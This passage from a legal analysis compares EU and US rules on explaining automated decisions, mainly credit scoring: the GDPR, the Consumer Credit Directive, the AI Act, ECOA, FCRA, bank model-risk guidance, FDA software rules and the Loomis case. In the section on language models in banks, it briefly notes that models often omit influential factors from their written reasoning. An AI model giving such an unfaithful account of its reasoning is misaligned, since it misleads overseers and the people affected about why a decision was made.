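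The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 fills much of this gap for ordinary loans. Its Article 18 applies if the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the decision. Górski notes that this threshold is much lower than the GDPR's, and few lenders today could assess an application without meeting it. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must include the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that buys its scores from an agency will need enough information from the agency to explain them.

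The Directive covers consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages or business loans. CK's phone contract would probably fall outside it too, because paying monthly for a continuing service does not normally count as credit. Like other EU directives, the Directive takes effect through national laws. In a country that has not yet passed such a law, an applicant generally can't rely on the Directive against a private bank.

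Article 86 of the AI Act extends beyond lending to areas such as recruitment. It applies when a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, takes a decision "on the basis of the output" from a high-risk system. It covers the sensitive uses listed in the Act, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could ask what part a ranking program played, even if a recruiter made the final choice.

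| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Those based on a high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful |
| Who must explain? | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The deployer |
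| What must they explain? | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, including the logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive covers that. This seems too broad, because a self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a work van is not acting as a consumer, so the Directive doesn't cover him. If a loan officer uses an AI score but makes a real decision of her own, the GDPR right doesn't apply either. Article 86 may then be his only right to an explanation. Article 86's start date depends on the AI Act's timetable, which the EU revised in a package that received final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final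 green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

### Explanation or justification?

It is still unclear what the Consumer Credit Directive requires a lender to say about the "logic" of its assessment. Górski lists possibilities ranging from a bare statement that the lender used AI to a complete set of formulas. He expects courts to look to the GDPR for guidance because the directive's wording resembles it, which would make the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment important here too.

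Górski thinks that technical explanations, including the output of SHAP and LIME, are of little use to consumers. In his earlier research, lawyers were unsure what to make of such explanations. He wants lenders to provide a justification instead, which would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and show how these lead to the decision. He compares this to a court judgment, which isn't expected to describe the judge's brain activity.

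A higher court can check a judge's reasons against the law, and if they support the outcome, it matters less what else the judge was thinking. But a convincing justification does not help a refused loan applicant if the lender's model based the refusal on something else. Under the GDPR, the requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" should prevent lenders from giving such a justification.

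A justification is more useful where the law sets a standard for the lender's reasons. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. If a faithful explanation shows that an applicant's postcode lowered her score, she could argue that her postcode is not such information, and she would not have to prove that she would have repaid the loan.

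### Has the EU changed Article 22?

Article 22 has not changed so far. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. The Commission's version would have listed the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and stated that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker.

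Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, largely rejected the new structure. Their first draft appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a German lobbying letter from April, complained that the second draft was practically the same as the existing Article 22. However, the preamble to the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still contained the point about contracts. That wording could let more lenders justify fully automated decisions as necessary for a contract, but they would still owe applicants an explanation.

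A proposed change to Article 15 could affect explanations more directly, because people ask for them by making an access request. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse this right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might have used this to refuse a request from an applicant who wanted to contest being denied credit. The May draft would instead require the organisation to show that the person had an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation.

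The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations on the final text can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to do so in February. Until a final text takes effect, people can rely on Articles 15 and 22 as the Court has interpreted them.

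## What does the EU AI Act require of those who build and use AI?

The AI Act mostly requires companies to document, test and supervise AI systems in sensitive uses before anyone asks for an explanation. Under the GDPR, a refused applicant has to ask for one. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have fewer duties. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both. None of these duties prescribes an explanation method or a level of interpretability.

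### Which systems are high-risk

The Act divides AI systems into four classes, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows as a pyramid. The top class consists of practices that the Act bans, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. The second consists of high-risk systems. The third includes systems such as chatbots, for which the main duty is to disclose that AI is involved. The bottom class covers everything else, such as spam filters, and is largely unregulated.

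An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety check, such as some medical devices. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list that includes recruitment, marking exams and scoring people's creditworthiness. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that does only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people, as credit scoring does.

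A system's risk class depends on its use, regardless of how opaque it is. A four-question decision tree and a large neural network are subject to the same duties if lenders use them to score consumers. Those duties are easier to meet with the tree, but the Act provides no other incentive to choose it.

### Documents and logs

In the European Commission's copy of the amended Act, Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the minimum contents, which include "the general logic of the AI system", the main design choices, what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". The provider must also assess which technical measures would help deployers interpret the outputs.

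The provider of the invented loan model could describe its logic in one line of algebra. For an ensemble of 500 trees, the provider might describe how it trained the trees and rank the features by their average Shapley values. Annex IV does not specify how to measure relevance, so another provider could use a different method and get a different ranking.

The documentation is for the authorities and for notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some high-risk systems before sale. Applicants have no right to see it. Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, so perhaps no outsider will read their documentation unless an authority asks for it.

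Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it lists what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A lender's log could therefore include an applicant's score and the time it was produced, but not the reasons for it. The log would be much more useful if it also included the applicant's data and the model version, because the lender could then rerun the case with one fact changed.

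### What "interpret" means

Article 13 comes closest to a rule on interpretability. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system lacks that ability may have nothing to describe.

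A loan officer can interpret a score of 40 in one sense if she knows that the cut-off is 60 and how often people with such scores default. She may still not know that a missed payment and high debt produced the score. Article 13 does not settle whether she needs to know this. It requires only an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", judged by whether the provider and deployer can meet their other duties. The Act's non-binding preamble supports a more demanding reading, because it refers to deployers understanding how a system works.

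Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, read these rules as promoting transparency by design over after-the-fact explanation. The Act's text contains no such preference. Article 14, on human oversight, refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which could include SHAP or LIME applied to a black-box model that has already been built. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, also presents explanation techniques as a way to meet Article 13.

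### Human oversight and the lender's duties

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act specifies the number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

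In some experiments, explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate, so showing reasons beside each score may not be enough to comply with Article 14. A lender would learn more about its oversight by slipping some wrong scores into a trial and counting how many its loan officers catch.

Article 26 covers the deployer, here the lender. The lender must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Any input data it controls must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The lender must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, but Article 26 does not require it to give reasons. An applicant who wants reasons has to rely on the GDPR, the Consumer Credit Directive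 or, in the remaining cases, Article 86.

Before using a credit-scoring system, a lender must also assess its likely effects on people's fundamental rights. The assessment covers who could suffer harm and how the lender would respond, but not individual decisions.

### General-purpose models

Large language models come under separate rules because they have no single purpose that would put them in a risk class. Article 53 requires their providers to document how they trained and tested a model, and to give this information to the authorities on request. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. All providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

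The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for recording facts such as the model's size, the sources of its training data and the energy used to train it. The European Parliament points out that, unlike official technical standards, the code does not give companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

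Suppose a software firm builds a credit-scoring system on another company's language model, and the system recommends refusing an applicant. The model's documentation may describe the training data and known weaknesses, but it can't explain a particular output such as this recommendation. The firm must still meet Article 13 because it is the provider of a high-risk system, even though it did not train the model. The Act requires the firm and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs.

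### Labels are not explanations

People often confuse the transparency duties in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, with explainability. According to the European Commission, providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, the use of emotion recognition, and AI-written texts on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed. An applicant who chats with a bank's AI assistant will therefore learn that it is AI, but Article 50 does not require the bank to explain how it calculated her score.

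### The new timetable

The duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, moved them to 2 December 2027. The GDPR changes in the same package are still only proposed, but this regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Some compliance guides, such as myctrl.tools' *Transparency and Information to Deployers*, still give the old date.

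| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks for older AI content generators; bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 11 to 14 and 26 for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
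| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, as the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the article before then.

Many systems may stay outside the high-risk rules even after that. If a system was already on the market or in use before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no deadline. A bank could introduce a credit model in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without having to meet the high-risk rules. But banks usually retrain their models as borrowers' behaviour changes, and the Omnibus does not specify whether retraining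 the same type of model on newer loans counts as a significant design change.

Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus's changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. This is a fair description of the changes to the duties on opacity, since the Omnibus left the wording of Articles 13 and 14 unchanged. Its main change to Article 11 lets "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category, use the simplified documentation form already available to firms in that category.

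### Fines

A company that breaches Article 13 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to deployers that breach Article 26 and to breaches of Article 50. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that the maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7%. Mills also cites a Commission estimate that compliance for certain high-risk systems costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system.

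Fines for small and medium-sized firms are capped at the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this to small mid-caps for most breaches. A small mid-cap lender with a turnover of €100 million could therefore pay at most €3 million for breaching Article 26, instead of €15 million. The Act's list of breaches that carry the €15 million maximum does not include Article 86, so the penalty for refusing to give the explanation that article requires depends on national law.

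### The missing standards

EU product laws often state a goal in general terms and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A standard could therefore settle what "sufficiently transparent" means in practice.

The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, according to the European Parliament. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work and checks, and does not specify how interpretable a model must be. The delay was one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. If a provider has no standard to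 follow, point 7 of Annex IV requires it to describe its own solutions in detail in the technical documentation.

The Commission has adopted guidelines on Article 50, but its guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in May 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website. The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the rules on documentation, transparency and oversight. The Omnibus extended this requirement to the deployer's duties in Article 26, but set no deadline for either set of guidelines.

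### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

A provider that has to choose between SHAP, LIME and other methods therefore has little official help. In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues scored ten methods against the Act. A lawyer on the team first worked out which properties each provision requires of an explanation. They fall into three groups:

- faithfulness, which includes naming the features that influenced the output and no others
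- robustness, meaning that explanations are stable and hard to manipulate
- complexity, meaning how short or detailed an explanation is

On this reading, an explanation under Article 86 should be short and concern one decision, while technical documentation should describe the whole model in detail. Methods that explain only single decisions, such as LIME and the counterfactual program DiCE, therefore cannot meet the documentation requirement.

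The researchers divided their ratings, which run from 1 to 5, by five. They averaged the results within each group, giving less weight to properties that the Act requires only partly, and then averaged the groups. For Article 86, SHAP got two 5s for faithfulness, two 4s for robustness and a 3 for brevity:

(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

| Provision | Highest overall scores |
|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
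| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence plots 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence plots 0.70 |

RuleSHAP uses Shapley values to extract if-then rules from a model. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes as one feature changes.

SHAP clearly scores highest for Article 86, but small changes in the ratings could change the order of the methods below it. The published ratings also give DiCE 0.67, the same as RuleSHAP. If the researchers had rated DiCE's stability 2 instead of 1, it would have scored 0.71 and come second. The rankings stayed the same when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary their own ratings. Dividing the ratings by five also gives a method 0.2 for a property it lacks completely. LIME, which got the lowest possible ratings for robustness, still scores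 0.40 for Article 86.

Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness also rest on the assumption that its Shapley values are exact, and they do not reflect the choice of reference case.

For technical documentation, the researchers suggest using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence and condensing the results into a short tree or set of rules. This summary is easier for an authority to read, but it is based on those results rather than directly on the model, so the provider would need to measure its fidelity to the model.

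## What explanations do US federal rules require?

No US federal law gives people a general right to an explanation of automated decisions. The strongest federal duty to explain covers credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that refuses an applicant must give its specific reasons, whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. Congress passed the law in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. Other federal rules on opaque systems apply to particular industries, such as banking and medical software, and several are voluntary.

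### The reasons a lender must give

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to ask for them. The applicant in the loan example scored 40, and the lender required 60. A letter that told her only that her score was too low, or that she did not meet the lender's internal standards, would break the rule.

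The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Each reason must accurately describe a factor that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out any principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

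The commentary therefore requires faithful reasons, although it does not use the word "faithful". If a lender uses both a score and a loan officer's judgement, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score is borderline and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both.

The ECOA also covers business loans, so a self-employed plumber can learn why a lender refused him a loan for a van. Businesses with revenues above $1 million generally have to request the reasons in writing.

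### Compared with whom?

Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for finding the principal reasons behind a score. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, both of which identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may also use another method that gives substantially similar results.

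The choice can change the main reason. Suppose 100 people apply to the lender in the loan example. Sixty have no problems. Ten have only a missed payment, ten have a missed payment and a short history, ten have high debt and a short history, and ten have all three problems. Thirty applicants score 60 or 65, at or slightly above the cut-off.

The commentary's methods assume that each factor has its own points, as on a scorecard. The loan model also deducts 10 extra points when an applicant has both a missed payment and high debt, so the table below uses Shapley values averaged over each comparison group. These values match the results of the commentary's methods for any scorecard that only adds up points.

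| Comparison group | Missed payment | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 applicants near the cut-off | −8.3 | −13.3 | −1.7 |
| All 100 applicants | −14.5 | −13.0 | −3.5 |

Two-thirds of the applicants near the cut-off had also missed a payment, so the refused applicant differs from them mainly in her debt. When she is compared with all applicants, her missed payment counts slightly more.

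With three features, the notice would probably list both reasons anyway, but with 87 features and room for about four reasons, the choice of comparison group can determine whether a reason appears. The group near the cut-off seems more useful to someone who wants to be approved next time, because its members only just passed. But both methods explain the score rather than the decision, so the lender could list the short history even though it made no difference to the refusal.

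### What the notice leaves out

A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, the commentary allows a notice to give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. An applicant can usually guess that much. "Credit history" is less clear, because the history could be too short or contain a missed payment.

The lender also doesn't have to say what would have changed the decision. The notice in the loan example can list debt as a reason without mentioning that paying it off would have been enough for approval.

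The law firm Debevoise describes the ECOA's requirement as "rationale explainability", meaning the main factors behind a decision. The law does not require an account of every factor and how the model combined them. This is a fair reading, but a lender using an ensemble of 500 trees must first choose how to divide the score among the factors, and that choice can change which ones rank as the main factors.

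### When the score comes from a credit agency

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a lender uses information from a credit agency. The lender must tell the applicant that it did so and give her any credit score it used in refusing her. It must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about her credit.

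These factors explain the agency's score, which may be only part of the lender's decision. Suppose an applicant's credit score is acceptable but the lender refuses her because her income is too low for the loan. The agency might list late payments and a short credit history as the key factors in her score, although neither led to the refusal. The commentary therefore states that giving the key factors does not satisfy the ECOA's duty to give reasons.

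The FCRA gives applicants a way to find mistakes. After a refusal based on a credit report, the applicant has 60 days to request a free copy from the agency. She can dispute any errors, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. If a missed payment in her file belongs to someone else with the same name, the refusal notice may indicate the problem, but she needs the report to find the false entry.

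### Does complexity excuse a lender?

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. As the law firm Krieg DeVault reports, a lender could not justify breaking the rules merely because its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. According to a footnote in the circular, lenders using after-the-fact explanation methods might not be able to comply if they could not validate the accuracy of the results, particularly for less interpretable models.

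A second circular, in 2023, concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons for refusing credit. Lenders could not tick the closest reason if it did not accurately describe the real one. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases would have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), withdrew 67 documents in all, including a 2024 circular that applied the FCRA to background dossiers and algorithmic scores that employers use in hiring and promotion. The CFPB said it withdrew the documents because of its new policy of generally not issuing guidance. It did not dispute their conclusions, and it planned to review whether to reinstate some of them.

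The duty to give reasons did not depend on the circulars. The ECOA itself says that a statement of reasons must contain the specific reasons for the refusal, with no exception for complex models. The commentary also still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons. If a lender breaks these rules, applicants can sue for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. A guide from the National Consumer Law Center, NCLC (2025), describes how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in such cases.

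A lender could now argue that the CFPB no longer regards the circulars as its official view, but this would not help a lender accurately state reasons it doesn't know. The loss of the footnote may matter more, because the remaining rules do not specify how a lender should check an explanation method such as SHAP. A lender and a court might disagree about how accurate an approximation has to be.

The CFPB changed Regulation B itself in April 2026, but the main changes do not concern the duty to give reasons. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three:

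- The rule effectively ends liability under the ECOA for "disparate impact", which means harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral.
- It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit.
- It restricts special credit programmes that for-profit lenders offer to disadvantaged groups.

The new rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, could make a faithful notice less useful to some applicants. Suppose a notice lists length of residence as a reason, and an applicant finds that this factor excludes far more Black applicants than white ones without improving predictions of repayment. She could previously have challenged this effect under Regulation B, but under the new rule she would generally need to show that the lender intended to discriminate.

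The rule may not last in its present form. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued the CFPB over all three changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from NCLC, one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs.

### What bank supervisors expect of opaque models

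Adverse action notices are for applicants, but bank supervisors also want to know whether a bank understands its own model. Model risk management is how a bank documents, tests, approves and monitors its models. For 15 years, banks followed guidance on it that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017. It asked banks to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand its workings, limitations and main assumptions.

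The three agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It no longer describes how detailed documentation should be, and says only that adequate documentation supports good risk management. It treats complexity as a source of risk. A bank weighs this risk together with the model's importance to its business, and tests important models more thoroughly.

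The passage most relevant to opaque models concerns "conceptual soundness", or whether a model's design makes sense. The agencies accept that examining the theory behind a model is not always practical, and suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. A bank could use SHAP to examine its tree ensemble. It could also compare the ensemble's results with those of a logistic regression. This comparison might reveal errors but would not explain how the ensemble reached its scores.

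The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The agencies recognise that the seller may keep the code, data or method secret, but they still describe it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, underlying data and performance. Methods that only require querying the model can help, although they reveal nothing about the seller's training data.

The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's handbook on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. According to an opinion piece in American Banker, the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models, whereas the old guidance was designed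 to fight the risk of using bad ones.

A bank that follows the guidance closely may still overlook harm to applicants. The agencies define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. One recommended test compares a model's predictions with what later happened. A model that wrongly refuses good borrowers can still do well on this test, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The guidance also doesn't apply to lenders that are not banks, whereas the ECOA applies to both kinds of lender.

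### Language models in banks

The new guidance covers tree ensembles and most neural networks that score borrowers, but not generative AI, such as large language models, or agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. In April 2026, the agencies planned to formally request information on how banks use both. Unnamed sources quoted by The Financial Express said that by June, regulators were asking banks about their use of AI, in writing and in conversation, but were not yet telling them what to do.

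The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The title is the Trump administration's official term for AI. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC wrote it with the help of AI and expects to update it regularly.

The OCC suggests classifying a system's risk by the possible consequences of failure, how independently it acts and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced language model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that a bank may consider explainability when assessing a system's risk.

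The framework acknowledges that opacity can make it harder for a bank to explain an outcome or notice that it is breaking the law, but it does not change banks' legal duties. A bank that denies an applicant credit on a language model's recommendation must still give accurate reasons under the ECOA. Models often leave factors that influenced their output out of their written reasoning, so the bank would need better evidence than the model's own account.

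### Medical software that a doctor can check

In medicine, federal law uses explanation as a condition for avoiding regulation. Software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

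- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition concerns opacity. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended that developers describe the software's purpose, inputs and intended patients. It also asked for a plain-language summary of the method, the data behind it and the results of any clinical studies. The software should also show the relevant facts about each patient and point out missing or unusual data. The FDA generally treats software for urgent decisions as outside the exemption, because a clinician has no time to review the basis for its recommendations.

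Suppose software underestimates the danger to patients with asthma, as the pneumonia model did. If the software shows that asthma lowered its estimate, a doctor is likely to notice the mistake. A statement that the developers trained the model on thousands of hospital records also counts as information about how the software works, but it would not reveal the mistake or help the doctor judge this recommendation.

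A developer can avoid FDA regulation only if the doctor can understand the basis for the software's recommendation well enough to make a decision without relying mainly on the software. Adding a list of Shapley values is not enough on its own. A model that finds patterns unknown to medicine would have trouble meeting this condition, even with a faithful explanation, because the doctor could not check the patterns against anything else.

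Software that fails the condition is still legal, but it may need FDA review as a medical device. The agency can allow an opaque model if the evidence shows that it is safe and effective. Software that reads X-rays goes through this review whether or not it meets the condition, because it analyses images. The exemption therefore gives developers a reason to make some systems easier to check, but they can rely on testing for systems that doctors cannot check.

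The FDA relaxed part of its guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version had excluded software from the exemption if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The requirement for independent review remains because it is part of the statute.

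### NIST's voluntary principles

The standards agency NIST has published more general advice, which no company is obliged to follow. Its 2021 report by Phillips and colleagues sets out four principles of explainable AI:

| Principle | What it means |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or how it works |
| Meaningful | The intended audience can understand the explanation |
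| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident |

An adverse action notice provides an explanation, and Regulation B requires it to be accurate. Whether it is meaningful depends on the applicant, since a bare phrase such as "length of residence" may not be enough. Regulation B does not address the fourth principle, knowledge limits. If a lender trained its model only on people with US credit records, the model should flag an applicant who has just arrived from abroad as someone it can't score reliably. A notice could list the principal reasons accurately even though the lender should not have used the score.

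NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) applies to AI more widely. It lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and divides an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under the measure function, an organisation should explain, validate and document its model, and interpret its outputs in context. The framework does not set a minimum score for faithfulness or require a particular method. A lender could use it to organise its checks, but following it would not excuse an inaccurate adverse action notice.

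### The federal call for interpretability research

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a large language model produced a particular output. The plan presented this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence, national security and other areas where lives are at stake, because it makes systems hard to predict.

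The plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, keeping AI systems under control and making them resistant to attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, would lead the programme with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan also called for prioritising these subjects in the government's next AI research strategy, and for a competition in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security weaknesses.

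Under the plan, NIST was also to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework. The plan contained no instruction to remove explainability and no proposal that companies explain their decisions to the public. Better tools for examining a model's internal calculations could eventually help lenders find the real reasons for refusing credit, but the ECOA already requires lenders to give those reasons.

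## What do US courts and states require?

The US Constitution gives people some protection when a government uses an opaque system to make decisions about them. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Procedural due process requires the government to tell people what it is doing and why, and to give them a fair chance to contest it. Private companies have no such constitutional duty, so people they turn down have to rely on statutes. Rules on automated decisions start to apply in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027.

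Courts decide how much notice and explanation the government owes by applying a test from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden on the government. An opaque system mainly affects the risk of a mistake, because it keeps people from seeing errors and pointing them out.

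### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, which rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis was high-risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment. The sentences added up to 11 years, six of them in prison.

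Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the calculation as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this kept him from checking whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information. The two sides disagreed even on how the program used his sex. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared him with other men.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in July 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could dispute its scores. He could also check the 21 questions and answers attached to it, such as how often the police had arrested him. Checking them would reveal a wrong arrest count, but not whether the scoring gave arrests too much or too little weight.

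The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report with COMPAS scores must warn them that:

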